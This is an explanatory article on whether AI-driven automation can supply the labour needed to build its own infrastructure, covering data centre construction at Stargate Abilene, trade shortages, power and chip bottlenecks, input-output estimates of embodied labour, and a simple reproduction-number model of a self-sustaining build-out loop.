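# Can AI-driven automation build the infrastructure it requires?

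## Why does automation need the labour it is meant to replace?

Automation driven by artificial intelligence (AI) takes a good deal of labour before it saves any, because AI runs on physical equipment and people build nearly all of it. This equipment includes computer chips, the buildings that house them, and the power plants, cables and cooling systems that keep them working. Many of the people who build it work in trades where employers already struggle to hire. Governments and companies hope that AI will relieve labour shortages by doing office work that people do now and, with robots, some of the physical work.

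Workers build the data centres that run AI, and AI takes over some work, perhaps including part of the work of building the next data centres. Some forecasters think this cycle could lead to an industry that expands with hardly any human workers, while others expect it to stall on jobs that machines cannot do. Much of the disagreement depends on fairly ordinary facts about the equipment and the people who make it.

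### From a chatbot's answer back to a gas turbine

When someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to draft a letter, the text comes from a model running on chips in a data centre, a large building full of computers. One such site, in Abilene, Texas, is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI construction through satellite images and public filings. Its review *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's capacity in April 2026 at 0.6 gigawatts of electrical power. Four of the eight buildings were running, and each of those four held about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Stargate's seven sites together should draw over 9 gigawatts, roughly New York City's peak demand.

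Compute is the capacity of computer chips to train and run AI systems. It requires physical inputs such as chips, buildings, power, grid connections, machines and materials. The AI supply chain is all the industries that make those inputs, from mines and chip plants to electrical contractors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the supply chain as a stack, with chips in one layer, data centres and their power and cooling in another, and broadband networks connecting everything.

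Building AI infrastructure takes workers from many trades. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), a TIME investigation of worker safety at Abilene, describes electricians, excavator crews, gravel layers, paving companies, people insulating pipes and uncrating glass panels, and drivers delivering concrete and electrical components. Oracle told TIME that some 8,000 people had worked 20 million hours on the first campus. OpenAI lists the construction jobs it expects from Stargate as "electricians, carpenters, laborers, truck drivers" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

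A data centre still needs a lot of work after its shell is finished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2025), a page of satellite observations, shows buildings five to eight roofed and structurally complete but still being fitted out. Electricians, pipefitters and cooling technicians do much of this work. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that an AI data centre takes considerably more electricians' time per megawatt than an ordinary one, because its wiring is more exact and has more backup built in. The site also needs a substation, where transformers lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use. Building and connecting the substation requires electricians and power-line workers.

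Abilene draws part of its power from the grid and part from gas turbines on the site. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe, the developer, applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant there five months before the public announcement of Stargate. The approval came six days later. Crusoe then ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and nineteen more in June 2025. It chose turbines adapted from jet engines over the large combined-cycle turbines that supply much of the American grid. The wait between ordering a combined-cycle turbine and having it in use had grown to as much as seven years. Making turbines also takes workers. GE Vernova, a turbine manufacturer, had more than 2,500 people in South Carolina, including manufacturing workers and engineers, when it announced an expansion of its Greenville factory.

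Nvidia designs the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC has done most of this in Taiwan, but who does the work is better documented at its newer plants in Phoenix, Arizona. The *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024), from CHIPS for America, the US government programme that subsidised the plants, estimates that building the first three would create more than 20,000 construction jobs and 6,000 manufacturing jobs over five years. Most of the permanent staff are engineers with degrees or technicians without them, and Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reported that Phoenix had far too few of both. Specialists from the firms that make chipmaking machines, such as ASML and Applied Materials, normally help to install them. TSMC fell behind schedule at its first Arizona plant partly because it lacked workers, and it sent experienced people from Taiwan to help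 the 12,000 workers already on site, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Send More Taiwanese Workers to U.S*.

The chain of labour extends further, to the factories that make the chipmaking machines and the mines that supply those factories. Economists call all the hours that go into a product, including those of its suppliers and their suppliers, its embodied labour. The drafted letter embodies a tiny share of an electrician's year in Texas and of a technician's year in a chip plant. Nearly all of that labour goes into building the equipment, before the AI answers any request, so a company that wants to double its compute has to find most of the workers before the extra compute can save any labour.

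### Scarce workers and two kinds of loop

Labour is scarce here when employers want more workers at the going wage than are available. Employers do respond by raising pay, which over a long enough period draws more recruits into a trade. But an apprenticeship in the skilled trades takes four to five years, according to CSIS, which also warns that workers in one trade are poor substitutes for those in another; a welder cannot fill in for an electrician. In the meantime, a contractor who offers higher pay mostly draws electricians away from other projects.

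CSIS also says that labour is a small part of a data centre's cost compared with hardware and energy. That is true of the wages paid on site, though the price of the hardware also includes wages paid at the chip plant and its suppliers. A labour shortage can still hold up a project even when labour is a small share of the cost. CSIS estimates that a data centre standing idle for lack of electricians ties up hundreds of millions of dollars.

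Data centre construction feeds back on itself in two ways. In a reinforcing loop, the effects of a change strengthen it, as when more data centres allow more AI, AI makes construction faster or cheaper, and builders put up more data centres. In a balancing loop, the effects weaken the change. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data centre projects are driving up demand and wages for skilled trades, worsening the shortage of workers and raising costs for homes and businesses. This also makes the next data centre more expensive to build.

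There is probably a slower balancing loop in training. An electrician with data centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, according to CSIS, while instructor jobs often pay $50,000 to $70,000. If the boom widens that gap, it draws away people who would have taught new electricians. Reinforcing and balancing loops can operate at the same time, so an example of one does not show which is stronger.

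### Four channels

AI could enlarge its own physical inputs through several channels, and it matters which one an argument relies on.

If software takes over most of an insurance clerk's tasks, the clerk can do other work. This helps build the infrastructure AI needs only if the clerk, or someone further along a chain of job changes, ends up in a job that the AI supply chain needs filled.

AI can do design and planning work, such as laying out chips, scheduling crews and preparing permit applications. How much time this saves depends on what is holding a project up. At Abilene the gas permit took six days, so faster paperwork on that permit could have saved at most six days, while the turbines took far longer. Elsewhere the delays are administrative as well as physical. Epoch AI notes that at least three of the seven Stargate sites burn gas on site to avoid the long wait for a grid connection.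 Planning may also come to include giving people instructions. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill expect a phase of human labour under AI direction before machines can build more machines without people.

AI can control machines, from excavators to robots that pull cable. This is the most direct way to reduce the number of workers a site needs, but it also adds robots to the list of inputs, and people have to make them.

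Finally, AI-driven automation can earn money that pays for building. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) centres its economic model on this idea. It treats artificial labour as a stock that grows with investment and earns income, part of which its owners save. "Breakaway" is the point at which savings from capital and artificial labour are enough to maintain automation and advance it further. A firm can meet this financial condition and still find no electricians to hire, in which case it bids workers away from other sites and feeds the balancing loop. Money helps more where it creates new capacity. *Musk tackles key AI power bottleneck with in-house turbine foundry* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a plan by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to make its own turbine blades because power equipment has become as scarce as chips. If the plan works, AI money will have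 added to the supply of turbines, once the foundry is set up and staffed.

### Why the circle is not a contradiction

An industry that needs its own product to make that product can still get started, as the history of machine tools shows. A machine tool is a powered machine for cutting and shaping metal, such as a lathe, and factories use lathes to make lathes. Early builders filed and scraped accurate parts by hand, built a machine from them, and used that machine to make more accurate parts for a better one. Steam engines had a similar history. They burned coal, and one of their first uses was pumping water out of coal mines.

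Automation's dependence on infrastructure that it helps to build is not circular, because the steps happen in sequence. Builders use this year's AI and machines to build next year's data centre, and people do the work that these cannot. Human labour gets the process started and can continue to fill any gaps that remain.

Logic alone can't settle whether automation can supply the labour it needs. Over its working life, a data centre has to save more labour than went into it, or automation will use more labour than it frees. The labour saved also has to be of a kind that the next data centre can use. An AI system that saved a million hours of bookkeeping might contribute nothing to building a substation. Finally, the saving has to come soon enough to matter. This is a real worry because buyers of gas turbines face delivery in 2032, as Robb (2026) reported this September in *AI Data Centers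 Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the others are met.

### Office work and manual work

The labour that AI infrastructure requires is particularly hard to automate because much of it is manual, while AI has advanced fastest in desk work. Roboticists have long known a version of this problem as Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, which holds that reasoning people find hard is often easier to automate than the perception and movement a small child manages without effort.

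The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed more than 700 energy firms, unions and educators for its 2025 employment report, and over half reported critical hiring bottlenecks. The shortages were worst in applied technical roles, which include electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers. These roles make up more than half of the energy workforce, compared with a quarter of jobs in the whole economy. Firms were already using AI to streamline permits, improve safety and train people in virtual reality, but the IEA judged that these uses did little to reduce the need for people in construction, operations and maintenance.

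This judgement was about the uses firms had found by late 2025, and better robots would change it. It is also less true of some parts of the AI supply chain. Chip designers and many chip-plant engineers work at screens, so AI can probably help them more than it can help people working in a trench in Abilene. Daniel Gonzalez, a truck driver who delivered electrical equipment to the Abilene site and is suing two of its contractors over an injury, told Chow, "Everything I do, it's all hands-on".

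If AI did all the desk work overnight, a project with one year of design and permits followed by four years of manufacturing and construction would still take four years. It is much harder to say whether manual work would permanently hold back the whole economy in the same way. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds a growth model in which it does, but the model assumes that some physical jobs are bottleneck tasks, meaning tasks that limit total output however much is done of the others. If compute is finite, people can keep these jobs just because automating them would take too much compute. If compute grows without limit, the result depends on the stronger assumption that at least one essential physical task can never be automated, however much compute is available. People who expect capable robots will reject that assumption, and the model cannot be used to test it.

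### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that AI helps build its own inputs, that this help is enough to sustain growth without more human labour, and that the growth would be fast.

AI already helps build the infrastructure it requires, though only modestly, as when a utility uses a language model to submit a permit application sooner. Self-sustaining growth requires far more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "an industrial base which grows itself" and can keep growing over many doublings without human labour as a bottleneck. According to the paper, this depends on human-level AI and dextrous robots that can replace almost all skilled human labour. The growth it describes is in physical goods, buildings and infrastructure, and may differ from growth in measured GDP.

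The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that replacing human labour could also make growth much faster. Factories can double physical capital in weeks or months, but the human workforce grows slowly, and capital is of little use without workers. If machines replaced almost all workers, the economy might double every month or so. Hanson also warns that many self-reinforcing loops are easy to imagine. For example, denser cities produce more innovation, which allows taller buildings and so denser cities. But Hanson counts perhaps five great jumps in the rate of growth in all of history, so nearly all such loops must be too weak to cause one. An example of AI speeding up a permit is therefore very weak evidence that the loop between AI and its infrastructure will sustain itself.

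Self-sustaining growth does not have to be fast. Machines that took thirty years to rebuild themselves without human help would sustain their own growth but hardly disturb the economy in the meantime. Growth can also be fast for a while without being self-sustaining. Work at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, and by April 2026 Epoch AI counted active development at all seven Stargate sites. Oracle reports 20 million hours of human work on the first Abilene campus.

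## How much labour does AI infrastructure need, and is labour the limit?

Most of the work that goes into a data centre is done in the factories that make servers, transformers and cooling equipment, and at their suppliers, rather than on the building site. Economists estimate this embodied labour from an input–output table, an official account of what each industry buys from every other. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Input-output matrix* shows how goods move from the industries that produce them, through the industries that use them to make other things, to their final buyers. Economists also need the number of workers each industry employs per dollar of output.

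### Adding up the suppliers

Suppose an economy has only two industries, equipment makers and builders, with these invented figures:

| | To make $1 of equipment | To make $1 of construction |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment bought | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Construction bought | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Direct workers per $1 million of output | 3 | 6 |

An order for $1 million of construction keeps 6 builders busy for a year. They buy $400,000 of equipment and $200,000 of subcontracted building work, and supplying these takes another 2.4 workers. Those suppliers' own suppliers add 0.96 workers, and the next round adds 0.38. Each round is 40% of the one before, so the total approaches 10 workers.

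If ℓ is the row of direct workers and A is the grid of purchases above it, the sum is ℓ + ℓA + ℓA² + …, which has a short form:

embodied labour = ℓ(I − A)^−1

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term (I − A)^−1 is the Leontief inverse, named after Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input–output analysis. In the example, its construction column contains 0.67 and 1.33, so delivering $1 million of construction to a final buyer takes $670,000 of equipment and $1.33 million of construction in total. That production requires 3 × 0.67 + 6 × 1.33 = 10 workers. The same calculation for equipment gives 5 workers. Government statisticians publish such inverses for real economies. In one US table, *Commodity-by-Commodity*, a dollar of livestock for final buyers requires about $1.21 of livestock production, because farmers buy animals too.

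The formula assumes fixed proportions, so an order twice as large needs twice as much of everything, and it assumes that every supplier can always deliver. It can therefore be used to estimate the labour needed to make a transformer, but not how long a buyer will wait for one. It also counts only what suppliers use up during the year, so it leaves out the labour that built longer-lasting equipment, such as the machines in a chip plant. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* adds this labour by estimating what it would cost to replace the capital each industry uses, and assuming that 40% of the money goes to construction and 60% to equipment makers. It measures capital use by the owners' share of each industry's output, which includes profit, so the correction is probably too large for very profitable companies.

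### The labour share of the whole chain

With wages per dollar in place of workers per dollar, the same formula gives the labour share of a supply chain, which is the part of the final price paid as wages across all its stages. One argument from 2026 is that this share is the most important unknown in predicting AI's effect on growth. AI could make growth independent of the size of the workforce if AI services came to make up most of the economy and if those services and their supply chains needed very little labour. Many people track the growth of AI revenue and investment, but hardly anyone had tried to measure the labour share, although it can be studied in existing industries without forecasting what AI will be able to do.

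The argument draws on Britain's Industrial Revolution. Land limited production there while it had to supply fuel and animal feed as well as food. Coal and steam power then replaced much of that fuel and feed, and growth sped up even though the country had no more land.

No estimate for the whole AI supply chain seems to have appeared since. The closest work, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, uses a 2017 US input–output table, but it replaces all human workers with robots and compute, so it cannot show how much labour the chain uses now. The natural starting point for an estimate is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*, which gives the number of jobs that $1 million of each industry's product supports directly and through suppliers. The bureau withdrew these tables in February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data, and planned to publish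 new ones with its next employment projections.

Even a good estimate of the labour share would settle less than the argument implies. The share depends on profits as well as technology. If competition halved the price of AI chips, their labour share would roughly double, even if the plants employed the same people. A low share also would not rule out delays caused by a lack of workers, as the case of data centre electricians shows.

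### A rough count for one gigawatt

The official tables did yield figures for individual industries before the bureau withdrew them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries* includes most of the stages that matter here:

| Industry | Direct jobs per $1 million | Supplier jobs per $1 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 10.25 |
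| Electrical equipment | 3.35 | 3.94 | 7.29 |
| Computers | 4.37 | 2.46 | 6.83 |
| Engines and turbines | 1.75 | 4.83 | 6.58 |
| Semiconductors | 2.96 | 2.75 | 5.71 |
| Electric power | 1.06 | 4.23 | 5.29 |

The data predate the AI boom. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which has an interest in showing how many jobs a factory supports, helped pay for the work. The table omits the institute's estimates of jobs created when workers spend their wages, because those jobs are not part of the labour needed to make a product.

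Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion is for servers and other computing hardware, and $14 billion is for electrical and cooling equipment, the building, construction labour and land. At the institute's rate for computers, the hardware would take about 205,000 worker-years to produce. The rest would take between 100,000 and 145,000, depending on whether the rate for electrical equipment or the rate for construction fits better. The total is between 300,000 and 350,000 worker-years per gigawatt.

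This is almost certainly too high. Prices have risen since the institute made its estimates, so a dollar now buys less labour, and much of the price of chips is profit. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main hardware businesses as oligopolies with high margins. But even if AI servers require only a quarter as much labour per dollar as the old rate for computers implies, the total would still exceed 150,000 worker-years. By comparison, CSIS uses 5,000 worker-years per gigawatt for labour on the data centre site itself.

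Much of the remaining labour is abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US imports of computers and parts were worth more than half of all investment in information-processing equipment, with servers coming largely from Mexico and Vietnam. A US table limited to domestic production leaves out the workers who make these imports, and one that treats imports as US-made counts those workers as if they had American productivity. Shortages of electricians in Texas and technicians in Taiwan can both delay the same data centre, but a US labour survey would detect only the shortage in Texas.

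### Workers on the building site

Estimates of on-site labour differ by a factor of about five. CSIS assumed 5 worker-years per megawatt, then divided that total among trades using official data on the commercial construction workforce. Its assumption can be checked against Oracle's 20 million hours at Abilene. At 2,000 hours per worker-year, that is 10,000 worker-years, or about 8 worker-years per megawatt if the hours cover all eight buildings and the campus reaches 1.2 gigawatts.

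A workforce study cited by the labour-market data firm Chmura puts the peak crew at 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt, for buildings that take 18 to 36 months to build. Even if the peak crew stayed throughout, the total would be 1 to 6 worker-years per megawatt. An analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, reported by Quartz (2026), implies a much higher figure. It assigns about $600 billion of $6.7 trillion in data centre investment to construction labour. The same share of Epoch AI's $44 billion per gigawatt would be nearly $4 billion, or about 26 worker-years per megawatt at $150,000 per worker-year, though McKinsey's category may include contractors' overheads and profits.

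National shortage estimates share this uncertainty. CSIS, a policy research centre, estimates that by 2030 the United States will need 63,000 more skilled workers than it would otherwise have if AI investment follows the path of the dot-com boom, and about 140,000 more if it resembles the electrification of the late nineteenth century. The researchers call these scenarios "sensitivity tests", not predictions. The high case assumes 50 gigawatts of new capacity. At 5 worker-years per megawatt for data centres and 6 for power plants, that requires about 550,000 worker-years, or 110,000 people at a time over five years. Most of the 140,000 therefore follows from the power forecast and the two worker-year figures that the researchers chose. The paper also recommends a new national consortium to train workers.

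The Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimates that US construction must attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026 to meet demand. *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026) cites this estimate in an article about data centres, but the figure covers the whole industry, including houses, roads and hospitals. The association represents employers, who benefit from public money for training and from a larger supply of workers. According to *US Construction Sector Sees Steady Job Growth with 120,000 New Positions* (Contractor, 2026), the industry added 120,000 jobs in the year to August, well below the pace the association called for, and unemployment among construction workers fell to 3.1%. Low unemployment suggests that contractors had trouble finding people, but the figures would be the same if demand had grown less than the association expected.

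Fore also reports an estimate by the electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, that electrical work accounts for 45% to 70% of a data centre's construction cost. The union trains electricians and negotiates their pay, so it gains when developers consider them indispensable. Its estimate presumably covers switchgear, cables and generators as well as wages. Electricians account for a much smaller share of the hours, about 18% on CSIS's figures, which allow about 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or 0.9 worker-years out of 5.

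At that rate, building 50 gigawatts of data centres over five years would occupy about 9,000 electricians at a time. Power plants would need more, and the rate may be too low, but US employers already have about 81,000 openings for electricians each year. The CSIS figures are therefore hard to reconcile with the projection in Fore's article that AI will require more than 300,000 new electricians over a decade, unless that total includes replacements for the roughly 200,000 who will retire.

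Some of the largest figures probably count the same people repeatedly. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, cites a projection that nearly 3,000 new US data centres could create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs. That is almost 1,600 jobs per data centre, close to the 1,500 workers who may be on a large site at its busiest. An electrician who moves from one site to the next would fill several of these jobs. Crews do move on after construction. Quartz reports that Microsoft's data centre in Quincy, Washington, had up to 500 builders and now has 50 permanent staff. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes employment across the industry as mostly temporary and concentrated early.

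A shortage in one trade and one region can also be severe even when the national labour force is large enough. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the workforce at Abilene above 5,000, and scales this up to 417,000 people for 100 gigawatts. That is about 5% of the roughly 8 million people employed in US construction. But 5,000 is a lot of people to find in and around Abilene, a city of fewer than 150,000. Fore reports that Microsoft employs electricians who commute up to 75 miles or move temporarily for a job.

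### Power plants, the grid and electrical equipment

The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about double the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025. AI facilities account for around three quarters of the increase. An earlier base case from the agency, cited in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), was similar for 2030, at 946 terawatt-hours, and projected 1,193 terawatt-hours for 2035.

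An extra 515 terawatt-hours a year equals 59 gigawatts running day and night. Since data centres rarely run at full power, they might need nearly 100 gigawatts of capacity to use that much. On CSIS's figures, building that capacity and the power plants to supply it would take about 1.1 million worker-years on site, or about 220,000 people at a time worldwide. Even if the data centre part of that estimate is five times too low, the total would be only about 600,000 people. The world has far more construction workers than this, so a general shortage of builders is unlikely to limit the expansion the agency projects. These totals are much weaker evidence against a shortage of electricians, power-line workers or welders who can work on high-pressure pipes.

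Running the new power plants takes few people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that utilities will be the fastest-growing major US sector from 2025 to 2035, at 9.8%, but this adds only 58,800 jobs. The bureau also projects 120,400 more jobs in computing infrastructure and related services, and 25.9% growth in an electrical manufacturing industry that makes batteries and fibre-optic cable. These figures forecast employment, so they do not measure a labour shortage. The bureau has less at stake in them than a trade association or union would.

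Power lines are a harder case. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* reports that the average US line worker is 52 and that a large cloud company typically wants power within 18 months, too soon for a new apprentice to finish training. PwC advises construction companies and investors, and the article recommends that they secure workers early. CSIS's figure for transmission is only 0.05 worker-years per megawatt, or 50 per gigawatt. If that is roughly right, a fairly small crew can do the physical work, and most of the wait for a grid connection must have other causes.

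### Chip plants

Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre, but the cost of building the plants that make them is only a small part of their price. If TSMC's production lines last five years, a cautious assumption, then Nvidia turned about $6 billion of depreciated TSMC investment into $200 billion of revenue in 2025, or 3 cents of plant and machinery per dollar of sales, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Even if building the plants took twice as much labour as assumed, the labour embodied in a dollar's worth of chips would hardly change.

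Nvidia and its suppliers could therefore afford to pay much more for technicians and construction crews. But even with more money, it takes time to train experienced workers, as TSMC's delays in Arizona showed. Labour affects when a new chip plant opens more than it affects what its chips cost. The closest figure in the official tables for the labour needed to make AI chips is 5.71 jobs per $1 million for semiconductors, but this is an average over an industry that also makes simple electronic components. A proper estimate would need staff numbers from TSMC, the memory makers and the firms that build their machines.

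### What projects are waiting for

Labour is the limit when a few more workers would bring compute into use sooner. It is not the limit at a finished building that has no power, and Song and colleagues report that such buildings exist. A data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. Waits for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, found waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines and, in some regions, queues of over five years for a grid connection.

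The time from planning a data centre to connecting it to the grid varies widely by location. Song and colleagues give 10 years for Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 for London, Frankfurt and Virginia, and 2.5 for Dallas. Developers in Dallas and Virginia buy transformers from the same manufacturers and can hire electricians from other states, so local grids and the rules for joining them probably explain most of the difference between the two places.

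Some of this delay would disappear without new equipment or workers. Grid operators usually check whether the grid could supply a new customer's maximum demand at the busiest moment of the year. An analysis that Song and colleagues cite found that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers accepted very small cuts in their use when the grid was strained.

Grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada, however, had paused new applications altogether. Near Detroit, a utility authority suspended the water supply to a data centre for 12 months. Hiring more electricians would not have lifted either restriction.

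Other shortages affect chip production. According to Greenpeace, market analysts in 2023 attributed limits on Nvidia's sales to a lack of advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins processors to fast memory. By July 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) was describing high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips use, as "becoming a binding constraint". Samsung and SK Hynix produce most of it, along with roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. The International Energy Agency's November outlook lists packaging, memory, power equipment and grid connections among the limits on data centre growth.

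Several sources closer to construction see labour as the main limit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calls the shortage of electricians the company's biggest problem in expanding its US data centres, Fore reports. PwC argues that the queue for grid connections is increasingly a secondary bottleneck, because projects with connections, permits and financing still cannot find crews. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Says US Needs an Army of Construction Workers, Electricians* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave the White House a similar warning while seeking government support for its building plans. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, however, ranks power as the primary constraint and skilled labour second.

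These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe projects at different stages. A developer with no grid connection has little reason to hire electricians and may never discover that they are scarce, while one that obtained power years ago will mainly notice that shortage. Companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, partly for lack of workers, but Oracle told Fore that its projects were on schedule.

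The fastest projects are evidence against labour as a general limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But their developers have the most money and can outbid others for crews and turbines. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, which gives these developers good reason to bid high. Smaller projects may meanwhile be waiting for the same electricians.

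Power equipment, grid access and certain chip components seem to limit total compute more than the number of builders does. Labour is a limit at some sites and in some trades. It would probably matter more if the wait for power shortened, because projects now in the queue would all start hiring.

### Equipment shortages that are really labour shortages

A shortage of transformers may itself result from a shortage of factory workers. Many of the coils in large transformers are still wound by hand, and a manufacturer that can't find enough winders will fall behind. But Newkirk and colleagues also report long backlogs for the special steel used in transformer cores. Steel mills employ only 0.81 direct workers per $1 million of output, according to the Economic Policy Institute, so those backlogs are more likely due to a lack of mill capacity than a lack of steelworkers. Hiring more coil winders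 would therefore shorten the wait for transformers only until the steel supply became the limit.

Gas turbines are similar, though the labour is further up the supply chain. Turbine makers employ 1.75 direct workers per $1 million, while foundries, which cast metal parts, employ 4.01. SpaceX's plan to make its own turbine blades suggests that castings are part of the problem. A blade foundry needs skilled people, but it also needs furnaces, moulds and an owner who believes that demand will last. If investment peaked in 2025, as in CSIS's low case, a manufacturer that had expanded for the boom would be left with an idle factory. If manufacturers hold back because they doubt that demand will last, more job applicants would not end the turbine shortage.

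Labour contributes less to the immediate shortage of packaging and memory. The plants are highly automated, and adding staff to a plant already at full capacity would not raise output much. New plants need construction workers and experienced technicians, so labour can delay the next increase in supply. But very few companies decide whether to build those plants. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration in each market of the AI supply chain and finds that it rises towards the raw materials. When a few firms control an input, they can keep it scarce even if workers are plentiful.

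Grid connections also require desk work. Engineers have to study how each new data centre would affect the network, and PwC reports shortages of people who can design substations and plan lines. These shortages explain part of the queue for connections, and AI could help with this work. The queue also depends on the rules about who goes first. Song and colleagues explain that developers rushed to apply before their projects were ready when operators served applicants in order of arrival, and that several operators now give priority to projects that are ready to build.

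Developers can avoid some of these waits, often by using more labour. Newkirk and colleagues compared ways to power an AI data centre across the continental United States. When they included the value of compute lost to delay, solar panels with batteries on a direct-current network were the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants became quicker to build. They cite an earlier estimate that such a system takes about two years to permit and build. CSIS assumes 6 worker-years per megawatt of new generation and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission. On these figures, if a data centre could have used spare grid capacity but builds its own power plant to avoid the queue, its power supply needs over a hundred times as much on-site labour.

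## When can such a loop sustain itself?

The loop between AI and its infrastructure can sustain itself if the workers AI frees build new capacity at least as fast as old capacity wears out. A small model makes this condition exact. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out prices, delays and demand for the extra capacity.

### Payback time and the reproduction number

A unit of automated capacity is a working bundle of chips, power and, where needed, robots that does work people did before. Building one unit takes b worker-years, including suppliers' labour. Each year the unit frees n worker-years of labour, after subtracting the labour needed to run and repair it. A fraction d of all units wears out each year, so the average unit lasts 1/d years. A share p of the freed workers can do building work, which here means any job in the AI supply chain, from wiring a substation to tending machines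 in a chip plant.

The labour payback time, b/n, is how long the unit must run to save as much labour as went into it. With b = 2 and n = 1, this is two years. If d = 0.2, the unit lasts five years on average and saves five worker-years, compared with the two that went into it.

Only some of those five worker-years can go into new units. The reproduction number, R, is the usable labour that a unit frees over its life, divided by the labour needed to build it:

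R = pn/(bd)

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people one infected person infects, with the same threshold of 1. If p = 0.8, the unit frees four usable worker-years, enough to build two more units, so R = 2. If p = 0.1, it frees half a usable worker-year, so R = 0.25. The unit still saves more labour than it took to build, and the economy as a whole is better off, but building one new unit would take all the usable labour that four such units free over their lifetimes.

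The growth rate follows from the same numbers. Suppose freed workers are the only builders. A stock of K units gives them pnK people, who build pnK/b new units a year, while dK old ones wear out. Capacity therefore grows at

g = pn/b − d = d(R − 1)

With p = 0.8, capacity grows by 20% a year. With p = 0.1, it shrinks by 15% a year without builders from elsewhere. It holds steady at p = 0.4. The formula is a one-product case of the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output.

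The loop's growth rate depends on the infrastructure's lifetime as well as on R. Jarvis's *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society* links the long-run growth of world energy use, about 2.5% a year, to a 2-to-1 return on infrastructure investment, spread over roughly 40 years. With R = 2, the formula above gives 2.5% a year for a 40-year lifetime and 20% for a five-year lifetime. Jarvis derives the return from the growth of energy use, so the match does not test the formula, but it does show how slowly a self-sustaining loop can grow.

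The model also counts all building work as one kind of labour, which can make the loop look easier to sustain than it is. Suppose a tenth of the two worker-years must come from electricians, and only 1% of freed workers can become electricians. R for electricians is then 0.01 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.25, even if the overall R is 2. The loop needs an R above 1 in every trade, except those where workers can be hired from outside.

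### What happens below the threshold

A loop with R below 1 still raises capacity. With b = 2, 1,000 builders who come from outside the loop and stay in the trade build 500 units a year. If no freed workers join them, capacity levels off at 2,500 units, where 500 wear out each year. If R = 0.25, freed workers join the builders, and capacity levels off at 3,333 units.

In general, a fixed outside workforce supports 1/(1 − R) times as much capacity as it would without the loop. The first 2,500 units free enough usable labour to maintain another 625, those 625 support another 156, and so on. These rounds add up in the same way as the rounds of suppliers in an input–output table. The multiplier is 2 when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9, so a modest improvement in retraining can raise capacity a lot in an economy close to the threshold but very little in one far below it.

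Early in a boom, it would be hard to tell whether the loop was above or below the threshold. If the 1,000 builders start with no units in service, after five years they have about 2,400 with R = 0.9 and about 2,600 with R = 1.1, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. After fifty years the figures are 15,800 and 43,000. The first approaches a limit of 25,000, while the second has no limit in this part of the model. Capacity can also grow for decades with R well below 1 if employers keep recruiting builders from elsewhere. Rapid growth in compute is therefore poor evidence that AI is sustaining its own construction.

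### How many workers would a gigawatt have to free?

The threshold is demanding: by a rough count, a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes 150,000 to 350,000 worker-years. Computing hardware accounts for about 50,000 of those worker-years in the low case and 205,000 in the high case.

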